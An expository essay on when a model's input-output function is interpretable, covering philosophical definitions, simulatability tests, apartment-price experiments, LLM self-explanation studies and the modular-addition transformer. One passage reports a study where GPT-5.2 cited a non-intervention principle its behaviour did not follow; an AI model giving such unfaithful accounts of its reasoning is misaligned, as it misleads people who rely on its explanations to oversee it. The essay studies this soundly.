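# When the function a model computes is interpretable to people

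## What it means to understand the function a model computes

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which people understand a model or an algorithm, and Beisbart and Räz (2022) use the word this way in *Philosophy of science at sea*, their survey of the philosophical literature. People can ask how training produced a model, what steps it carries out on an input, why it gave a particular answer, or what it does across all the inputs it might receive. The last of these is the model's function, the mapping from inputs to outputs. Researchers in different fields have proposed different conditions that might make a function understandable to a person: someone can state a computation that yields its outputs, describe an informative pattern in the model's parameters, or learn how it behaves by trying inputs.

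### Models, parameters and functions

Most of the discussion concerns supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples labeled with the right answers. Räz (2024) describes the setup in *ML interpretability*. The dataset consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from an unknown distribution P(X, Y), where each x is an input and each y is the correct output. The aim is to find a function f from X to Y whose predictions f(xᵢ) are close to the true yᵢ, as measured by a loss function. An engineer picks a model M, which is a computing scheme with adjustable numbers called parameters, and runs a learning algorithm that changes the parameters until the predictions fit. The engineer then tests f on new samples from the same distribution, because a function that only reproduces its training examples is not much use.

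A linear model f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ might predict the price of a flat from its floor area X₁ in square metres and its age X₂ in years. Before training, the formula covers an infinite family of functions. Training might set β = 50,000, w₁ = 3,000 and w₂ = −400, and the model then computes one function from that family. It predicts a price of 50,000 + 210,000 − 8,000 = 252,000 for a 20-year-old flat of 70 square metres. A neural network has far more parameters, mostly weights on the connections between its units, and a longer computation, but once training stops it too computes one fixed function. Räz considers only continuous inputs and outputs, but the definition is easy to extend. For a language model, the input x is a stretch of text and the output f(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each word or word fragment that might come next.

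A function in this sense does not include the steps used to compute it. The expressions 2(x + 3) and 2x + 6 describe different operations in a different order, but they define the same function because they give the same result for every x.

### The function, the steps and the training

Räz uses the term "functional interpretability" for the degree to which a person understands f as a whole. This is separate from understanding a model's inner workings and from understanding how training produced the model. An earlier version of the paper, Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, says more bluntly that although an algorithm can represent f, the aim is to understand the input-output relation, not the computations. Both versions still consider inner workings in so far as they help people understand f. That seems sensible, since people often understand a function by learning some way to compute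 it, though not necessarily the model's way. If a network computes 2(x + 3) by a convoluted route through a thousand weights, someone who knows the formula 2x + 6 understands its function perfectly and may have no idea how the network computes it.

Räz gives two reasons for focusing on the function. Making predictions is the main purpose of supervised learning, and people cannot ask why a model behaves as it does until they know, to some extent, what it does. The function also affects more people than any other part of a model. An applicant who wants to challenge an automated decision has to know what the decision is, regardless of how the model produced it.

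Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program follows. Climate models often lack it because programmers add local fixes over the years with no theoretical motivation, so the algorithm on paper may no longer be the one that runs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found integration errors that others in the field had not noticed. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would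 not reveal this. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

Räz describes functional interpretability as a variety of Creel's functional transparency, but the two differ slightly. Creel means knowledge of the algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Someone who knows that a program computes 2x + 6 knows the whole function, but may not know whether the program doubles x and then adds six or adds three and then doubles. For neural networks, the gap between knowing the function and knowing the algorithm can be wide. Creel points out that a person with the weights could in principle trace thousands of neurons' responses to an image and so predict the classification, without understanding how the learned algorithm produces that result.

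A third taxonomy, from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), is probably the most influential among computer scientists. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning algorithm, as when mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution. Lipton contrasts these three with post-hoc interpretability, which is useful information that people extract from a trained model, often without finding out how it works. All of these notions bear directly on what a finished function does except algorithmic transparency, which concerns training.

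### One prediction, the whole function and the world

Creel objects to simulatability as Lipton states it, because being able to step through the process that links one input to one output is not enough to make a whole model transparent. A program might have a single path that anyone can follow, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, while the rest is impenetrable. Calling that program transparent would make transparency depend on how simple a program's simplest path happens to be. Creel allows that Lipton may have meant every path. Even then, there can be infinitely many possible inputs, and nobody understands a function by going through them one at a time.

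Functional interpretability is therefore global. Most methods of explainable AI, the branch of computer science that builds tools for explaining models, aim to explain single predictions, such as the one for a particular patient or loan. Räz holds that understanding the whole function is preferable to such local explanations if other things, including accuracy, are equal. For the flat-price model the two are nearly the same, since an extra square metre adds 3,000 to the price of any flat. Only linear models compute a function whose local shape is also its global shape.

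Understanding a model is also different from using it to understand the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A doctor who notices that the output falls when asthma is present has understood the function correctly, but if the doctor concludes that asthma protects people from pneumonia, they have misunderstood the world and might send the wrong patients home. Räz sets aside understanding of the world, and with it the question of whether the model's predictions are true.

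Some philosophers think that understanding the world with a model doesn't require much understanding of the model. Beisbart and Räz report Emily Sullivan's argument that scientists are limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to its target. On her view, a network that identifies melanomas can teach scientists about melanoma even if its workings stay obscure, provided the link is well supported. Räz and Beisbart have disputed this elsewhere. If Sullivan is right, functional interpretability is worth less to science than it might appear, but her argument doesn't change what functional interpretability is.

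*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes the function a model has learned from both a simpler approximation that people can interpret and the natural phenomenon under study. It argues that critics of post-hoc methods tend to judge the approximation only by its faithfulness to the learned function, when the purpose in science is insight into the phenomenon. That may be fair for science, but faithfulness is the right test for someone who wants to understand the function itself.

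### What it takes to grasp a function

In one sense, an exact explanation of any model's outputs is already available. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable by the ordinary standards of the philosophy of science. On one classic view, an explanation is a sound deduction from premises that include at least one law. Extra premises make the deduction harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. A printout of a billion weights, together with the rules of arithmetic, entails every output of the network. Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting rather stipulative, because researchers who want interpretability do not usually think they already have an explanation. The disagreement is partly about words. An exact account that nobody can follow is of little use either way, so a definition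 of interpretability needs to specify what it means to understand an account.

One such view treats understanding as an ability. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, a person understands something to the extent that they can make correct what-if inferences about it. For a model's function, this would mean being able to say what the output would be if an input were higher, or which change to that input would bring the output below some limit. Other people can check whether these answers are correct. Feeling that one understands is not evidence of understanding on this view, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski cite psychological studies in which people overestimated how deeply they understood.

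Kuorikoski and Ylikoski allow the reasoner to use external aids such as pencil and paper or a computer, and they treat the person and the aid together as the one who understands. But they write that understanding a model involves more than being able to solve it. It includes knowing how the results change with local changes in the assumptions, adapting the model to new situations, and judging which parts matter most for its application. Their account therefore at least partly avoids implying that anyone with a copy of a network and a laptop already understands its function, just because they can run it on any input and read off the answer. It is still not obvious how much of the inferential work the computer may do.

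The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, writing about scientific theories, are stricter on that point. They propose that a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations" (quoted from de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of it). Räz applies the idea to functions, where a plot often lets a person anticipate the behaviour. Running a network on an input is an exact calculation, so the laptop's owner doesn't meet the criterion by doing so. However, the criterion is only a sufficient condition, and scientists might find a theory intelligible in some other way. It also depends on people's skills, which vary a good deal between audiences.

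The reviewer worries that de Regt's wider account of understanding would let in just-so stories, since these can be intelligible, consistent and adequate to the facts they were made to fit. Explanations of models carry the same risk, because a story about what a network does can be easy to reason with and still false. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's demand for correct inferences rules out such stories, and de Regt and Dieks's ban on exact calculation rules out the laptop case, so it seems sensible to use both criteria. By this combined standard, a person who understands a function can say correctly how it behaves without computing it in full.

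Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, because people can answer more or fewer questions, more or less precisely. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski measure it by the number and precision of correct inferences, and Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* adds their diversity as a third measure. A continuous input has infinitely many values, so "most questions" has a meaning only relative to an input distribution, which is the range of inputs on which the account is meant to hold, with their frequencies. Some correct answers are also more valuable than others, and a person may reasonably care most about the inputs where mistakes have serious consequences.

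Räz has a more practical reason to treat understanding as a matter of degree. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, is easy to grasp when it is small but not when it is huge. An all-or-nothing notion would require a threshold size at which understanding stops. Setting such a threshold requires a single scale, and Räz doubts that there is one. More inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves and more interactions between inputs generally make a function harder to grasp, and a designer can often reduce one of these only by increasing another.

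### Newton's law and a neural network

Gambhir (2025), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" In ML and Physics*, a lecture for physicists, compares two models of gravity. Each takes the masses and positions of heavenly bodies and returns the forces between them, and each has parameters fitted to astronomical data. One is Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is the only parameter. The other is a neural network with many weights. Gambhir does not rig the contest in favour of the law. The network is more flexible and can fit the data better, while Newton's law cannot reproduce the predictions of general relativity. What the law has is that a person can work out its properties without plugging in numbers. It guarantees closed orbits, for example, and it plainly breaks down as r approaches zero, so physicists know not to use it there.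 Nobody can read such things off the network.

The example shows all three things that might make a function understandable. First, a person can write the law on one line and work out a force with a pencil. This is articulable computation, which means that a person can state a computation that yields the model's outputs and is brief enough to follow. The idea comes from Lipton's simulatability and is close to Gambhir's definition, which says a model is interpretable if a person can reproduce or approximate it with little computation or low uncertainty. It is also related to Creel's functional transparency, but articulable computation requires a match only with the model's outputs, not with its algorithm. Someone could write out the network as a formula too, but it would be far too long to follow.

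Doubling G doubles every gravitational force, so physicists can call G the strength of gravity. If their estimate of G is 1% too high, every force is 1% too high and circular orbits are still possible. Gambhir describes such meanings as shortcuts to calculation. G is an example of describable parameter structure, which means that the parameters form a pattern that a person can describe and that shows how the function behaves. The idea is in Lipton's decomposability, and in Räz's observation that the weights of a linear model translate directly into the behaviour of f, as when w₁ = 3,000 means 3,000 more for each square metre. In a large network, a pattern across many weights would be enough, even if no single weight had a meaning of this kind. The pattern has to be informative about behaviour, so "all the weights lie between −1 and 1" would not qualify, because it describes the parameters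 but shows next to nothing about the function.

Finally, anyone who looks at the law can see that doubling the distance quarters the force, because G m₁m₂ / (2r)² = F/4. A person who had only a sealed box that computed the law could also find this out, by entering distances of 1, 2 and 4 and watching the force drop to a quarter and then a sixteenth. This is exploration of behaviour, in which a person learns how the function behaves by choosing inputs and observing outputs. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that people usually come to understand a model better by manipulating it, or "toying with it", and Räz counts watching how the output responds to the input as a way of grasping f. Post-hoc methods often work like this too. Gambhir's example is the Shapley value, a rough measure of how much each input contributes to the output on average, which might show that heavier objects contribute more to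 the network's forces. This gives a little understanding of the network. Trying three distances shows how the network behaves at those distances, but the ratio may be different at the next one. The same is true of the sealed box, and three trials are enough only for someone who already has reason to expect a simple rule.

Newton's law is a slightly misleading example because it meets all three criteria, and functions often meet only some of them. Gambhir rates a pseudo-random number generator as barely interpretable even with the code available. A short program can state the whole computation, but a person still can't anticipate the next number without running it. Every weight in a linear model with thousands of inputs has a meaning, but Lipton argues that such a model could be less transparent than a compact neural network because nobody can take in so many weights together. Outsiders can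 only explore a proprietary language model by typing things in and reading the output, because they have neither the code nor the weights.

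## Predicting the model's outputs as a test of understanding

Researchers usually check whether people understand the function by asking them to predict the model's output, whichever of the three criteria those people rely on. Someone who has a formula for the function, has read its parameters or has tried a few hundred inputs should predict the output better than someone who has done none of this. But a person might pass this test without understanding the function, or fail it despite understanding it fairly well.

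### Running a model by hand

The best-known version of the test is simulatability, Lipton's requirement that a person can step through the model's calculations in reasonable time. It comes from the idea that a model is transparent, in the strictest sense, if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a minute and a week are only four orders of magnitude apart. But some models fail under any interpretation of "reasonable". A person doing one multiplication per second would need over thirty years to run a network with a billion weights once.

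A model can be large even when each of its predictions is easy to work out. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have a million end points, but a person has to answer at most twenty questions to get a prediction. Lipton therefore suggests there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. Size seems more relevant to understanding the whole function because, as Creel points out, one easy path reveals little about the rest.

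*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post on AI alignment, objects that simulatability excludes any model that outperforms people. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves by sampling many possible continuations. A person who could work through a strong program's calculations in reasonable time could play as well as the program. Nobody can work through them that quickly, but programmers understand tree search quite well.

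The post proposes "theory simulatability" instead. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, gives up access to it, and then has to run it from memory with a pen and blank paper, taking as long as necessary. This allows more time than Lipton does but is stricter about what the person can consult, since nobody can memorise large matrices of weights. Tree search passes this test, but an ordinary neural network fails unless the person has worked out what it does in terms short enough to remember.

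Passing this test still shows knowledge of the algorithm more than knowledge of how the function behaves. A person could work through a tree search on paper for years without knowing which move it would output until the end. The post seems to accept this, and argues that for safety it matters less why a system made a specific decision than whether it is running "bad cognitive policies". Someone who wants to anticipate the outputs also needs to know how the function behaves.

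### Prediction as a formal definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn prediction into a definition of interpretability, which they call inference equivariance. Let m be the model's function, and let h be the function by which a person reasons from inputs to answers. A translation τ turns the model's variables into the person's terms. Then m is interpretable to h through τ if, for every input x,

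τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

The left side applies the model and translates its output, while the right side translates the input and lets the person reason from it. The function is interpretable if both sides always give the same answer.

One example is a model that takes two features of an object, X₁ and X₂, and outputs Y. The known cases are (0, 1) → 1, (0, 0) → 1 and (1, 0) → 0. Suppose the objects are the digits zero and one in various colours, and that X₁ means "one", X₂ means "red" and Y means "even". For the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person given the translated input, "not a one, not red", concludes that the digit is a zero and therefore even. For (1, 0), the model's translated output and the person's answer are both "odd". A translation that turned both X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1 into "one" would fail, because the person would have to give the same answer for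 (0, 0) and (1, 0), while the model gives different outputs.

The three cases do not include a red one, (1, 1). A person who reasons about parity will predict 0 for it, but the model may respond to colour in a way the other cases don't reveal.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that every function is interpretable in principle, since some h and τ will always satisfy the equation. This is almost trivially true, because one can leave the inputs untranslated and let h be a copy of m. The definition therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies which functions a person can actually carry out, and they accept that interpretability is relative to the user. They also treat it as a matter of degree, because the equation may hold for some inputs and not others. One could measure that degree as the share of an input distribution on which the person and the model agree.

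Checking predictions of a model's output on every possible input is impractical even when the inputs are small. With D yes-or-no inputs, a complete table of the function has 2^D rows. A black-and-white image of just 10 × 10 pixels gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, rows. At a billion rows per second, the check would take about 40 trillion years.

They shorten the check by replacing the inputs with a smaller number K of concepts, such as "one" and "red". If the picture affects the output only through its concepts, a table with 2^K rows is enough. For a 32 × 32 picture of a red zero, they count three comparisons (for "one", "red" and "even") instead of 1,024 for the pixels, and the result applies to every other picture with the same concepts. They prove that such a shortcut exists exactly when the concepts are fewer than the inputs, the concepts retain all the information that matters to the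 output, and the translation is sound, meaning that the person and the model apply each concept to the same objects.

These are strong assumptions. The paper acknowledges that finding a set of concepts that loses nothing is not trivial. Whether the model applies "red" to the same pictures as a person also depends on every possible picture, so at least part of the work remains. People can also save effort without concepts. If a person knows that a function of 100 yes-or-no inputs is linear, 101 well-chosen trials are enough to confirm their predictions for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of inputs. But they can't learn from those trials that the function is linear. They have to learn that from the parameters or from whoever built the model.

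### Correct answers without understanding

A person with a complete look-up table satisfies the equation. They can give the right output for any input, and can answer a what-if question about a particular input by looking up a second row. But they may still not know whether the output always rises with the first input, or which inputs push it above some limit.

One reply is that for a small function there is nothing more to know. Someone who can see all four rows of a function of two yes-or-no inputs can see every pattern in it. The objection applies only to tables too long to survey. Lipton's time limit doesn't exclude those tables, because finding an entry among a million sorted rows takes only about twenty comparisons. Theory simulatability does exclude them, because nobody could remember the rows. Another solution is to ask about trends and ranges instead of single values, because a person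 cannot answer such questions by looking up one or two rows.

Following steps by rote raises the same problem, and there is experimental evidence on this. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The models had two to five inputs and gave yes-or-no answers. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that took them through every multiplication and addition. They were then asked for the new output after a slight change to one input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.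 Guessing would have given 50% accuracy on either task.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

So people could run the network with better than chance accuracy, but afterwards they could hardly say how a small change to the input would affect the output. Slack and colleagues report that the 54% was not distinguishable from guessing. That may be slightly too harsh, because they corrected for 28 statistical tests and the figure would have passed the usual significance threshold without the correction. The result for trees is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because a participant with the diagram can trace the changed input from the top in a few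 seconds, again by rote. Still, the gap between the network and the regression is informative, since the two worksheets looked much alike and participants did about equally well on the original input.

The experiment also gives some idea of where "reasonable time" ends. Some participants needed more than half an hour for one pass through a network, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations.

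Barbiero and some of the same co-authors have since changed their position. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) calls the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)". It also requires that the model discard irrelevant information, that its variables mean what the user takes them to mean, and that its structure be of a kind the user can reason about. The paper illustrates the last requirement with a model that tends to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can only think in weighted sums will wrongly expect an even higher score when both are on. A researcher who can add a correction for that case will predict correctly.

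*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the theory that leaves prediction out of its premises and lists simulating the output as one of several things a user might want to do. It gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but which no human can meaningfully process. A patient person with a checklist could still apply that rule correctly every time.

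### Understanding without exact answers

Understanding a model does not seem to require predicting its exact outputs. Suppose someone has forgotten the weights of the flat-price model but remembers that price rises with area and falls with age, and that ten extra square metres outweigh fifty years. They cannot work out that the model will price a particular flat at 252,000, but they can say which changes would raise an estimate and, in many cases, which of two flats the model will price higher. On de Regt and Dieks's criterion, which concerns qualitative consequences without exact calculation, this person may understand the function better than someone who works out 252,000 on a worksheet.

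People usually can't predict the exact output of a model that writes text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises news and explains that a summary should include the key event. Given an article on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, a reader can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. The explanation is useful because it narrows down the possible outputs.

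*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, and argues that tests of explanations should allow for this. If the function's output is a list of probabilities, a person can in principle predict the list, but a test that scores the person against one sampled answer will partly measure luck.

It seems essential that people who understand a function get some questions right that they would otherwise have got wrong. These questions may be about values, comparisons or ranges. How well people answer without understanding the function is therefore an important baseline, because they can often guess a model's output from general knowledge of the subject.

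### Experiments with apartment prices

The early experiments with people used models small enough to fit on a screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first, which used apartments on New York's Upper West Side, participants saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it priced a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet at $1,015,000. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the presentation.

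Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients made the smallest errors, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no coefficients. Both results appeared again in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels, although the researchers had not planned the comparison for the eight-input model in advance.

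This result suggests that an exact account of a model isn't enough for people to predict its outputs. Participants who saw eight coefficients could have calculated the answer to the dollar, and each coefficient had a plain meaning. Presumably most of them didn't do the arithmetic, and the researchers suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed them. But in a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-input model made initial estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, perhaps because they had memorised the two coefficients from earlier apartments. Estimating a model's outputs from remembered coefficients is roughly what theory simulatability requires.

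The experiments also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The two-input model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $1,516,000 because it did not account for the unusual layout. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the model's coefficients corrected this price less than others did. This difference did not appear in the third experiment, where participants had written down their own estimates beforehand, and in the fourth it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

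Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rightly found this surprising, but it is a weak objection to prediction as a test of understanding the function. Correcting the price takes knowledge of apartments, and someone can know exactly what a model will output without knowing that the output is silly. The researchers could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd apartments. So people who have time to study the parameters can foresee where a model will go wrong, even if most people in an online experiment don't.

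### Predicting a language model's answers

A large language model has too many coefficients to show to people, so recent experiments mostly give them the model's own explanation of an answer. The participant sees a question, the model's answer and sometimes the explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a related question. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict the answers of GPT-4, by then an old model. They wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each of 50 yes-or-no questions, for example by changing "all birds" to "some birds". Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

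The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, and some of it may come from a second look at the question. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as modest and acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects well. Confidence rose much more than the gain in accuracy would justify.

The participants' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide school lunches to eligible students, and a participant could apply the same point to the next question. Explanations misled participants when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

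Larger studies replace the human participants with other language models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them about patients, employees, bank customers and the like. Five other models predicted the answers. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

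(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 79%, for example, would score 9/30, or 30%. All 18 models scored above zero, with a range from 11% to 37%. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's human participants scored about 5%, although the questions were different.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations carry some information about the model that an outsider cannot get from the question and answer. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which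 would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of avoiding active intervention in its explanation, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

It is unclear how far such results apply to people. When Hong and Roth gave the same questions to a language model and to human participants, the model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, which is low for yes-or-no answers.

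Explanations also seem to help less when the behaviour is strange. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, again with language models as the predictors. For the two models whose explanations it tested, the ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the output were often wrong.

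## Stating the computation in an equation, a program or words

A language model's explanation of one answer covers that answer and perhaps a few similar ones. Articulable computation requires a statement that covers the whole function. More exactly, there must be an account, in a language its reader shares, that is short enough to follow and that reproduces f within a stated error on a stated input distribution. Let g be the function that a reader gets by following the account, and let D be the input distribution. The account is accurate enough if, for an input x drawn from D,

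Pr( |g(x) − f(x)| > ε ) ≤ δ.

Here ε is the largest error the reader will accept on one input, and δ is the share of inputs on which the account's error may be larger. If the output is a label such as "approve" or "reject", only δ matters, and it is the share of inputs that may get the wrong label.

An author can nearly always shorten an account by raising ε or δ or by narrowing D, so a claim to have stated a model's function means little without specifying all three. "Short enough to follow" is harder to define. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe explanations as compressions of data, but note that a zip file is also a compression and doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original, so brevity is necessary but not sufficient. They also want explanations to be "runnable", meaning that someone could turn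 them into a working program. This seems a sensible requirement for accounts of functions too, because an account that doesn't determine g(x) can't be right or wrong about x.

### Equations, programs and plain language

An equation suits a function with a fixed number of numerical inputs. Its main advantage is that people can do algebra on it, for example to work out from Newton's law of gravity that doubling the distance quarters the force. A program can also contain loops, conditions and memory, so a few lines can cover inputs of any length. "The sum of the last five numbers" is a simple program, but it is awkward to write as one equation for a list of unknown length. Programs are harder to do algebra on, and the output of even a short one can be impossible to predict, as with the random number generator.

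Plain language is the quickest to understand, partly because it uses concepts the reader already has, but it leaves some cases undefined. A reader can use "output the most frequent character" to predict the output for nearly all texts, but not for one with three a's and three b's. A program for the same task has to output something when there is a tie. A good account may therefore need both a sentence that people can reason with and a program or equation that specifies exactly what the sentence means.

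### Addition modulo 113

The best-known worked case is a network that adds modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 from the total if it is 113 or more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind most language models, to do this. It received two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and scored each possible answer c. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these first, and got the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

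From the weights, they worked out that the network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network's first matrix converts a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb. Its middle layers then combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

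Its output matrices score every candidate c with a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because w is a multiple of 2π/113, this happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a difference of 113 changes the angle by a whole number of turns and leaves the cosine the same.

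The sum is easy to do by hand on an ordinary clock, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. As an example, we can add 4 hours to 10 o'clock. The 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and the 4 is at 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.866. The first identity gives (0.5)(−0.5) − (−0.866)(0.866) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.866)(−0.5) + (0.5)(0.866) = 0.866. The candidate c = 2 is at 60°, where the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is 0.866, so its score is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The score is 0.866 for 3 and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock from 2. The answer is 2 o'clock, which has the highest score.

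With 113 hours and a single frequency, k = 1, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network instead adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, because all five cosines equal 1, and the next number up scores about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores (113 for each of the 12,769 pairs). Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raised the network's loss, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple polynomials in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

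The accuracy of the account depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the top-scoring answer, "add and take the remainder" is exact. The network's average loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a single wrong answer would have pushed it above 7 × 10⁻⁵, so it answered all of them correctly. If the output is the full list of scores, the reader needs the sum of cosines, which leaves 5% of the variance unexplained. Replacing the network's scores with the sum of cosines lowers the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the mismatch doesn't hurt performance on the task, but it is still an error in the description of the network.

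The researchers also knew the function before they began, because they had made the training data. They discovered only the algorithm, so the case is weaker evidence that people can find a short statement of a function nobody has written down.

A function or algorithm can also look complicated in one language and simple in another. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. When researchers broke its weights down into waves suited to addition, nearly every frequency appeared, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. A version of the analysis suited to multiplication leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding discrete logarithms, which are exponents in modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵ = 243, which has a remainder of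 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. Someone who doesn't know discrete logarithms will need a longer explanation of the algorithm, but can still understand the function as "multiply and take the remainder".

### Extracting equations

Symbolic regression is an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The data can come from measurements or from a trained network. If they come from a network, the formula is a candidate statement of f.

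The search for an equation now works well when a short formula exists. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) first fits a neural network to the data and then looks for an equation. It recovered all 120 physics equations in a standard benchmark exactly from noiseless data, with a median time of six minutes on one processor core. With 10% noise, it recovered close to half. *MorphingNet* (2026) builds a network that is itself a formula and then simplifies it, in one case from 1,478 constants to 9. It found the formula that generated the data in 96 of 104 cases where its library contained the necessary functions.

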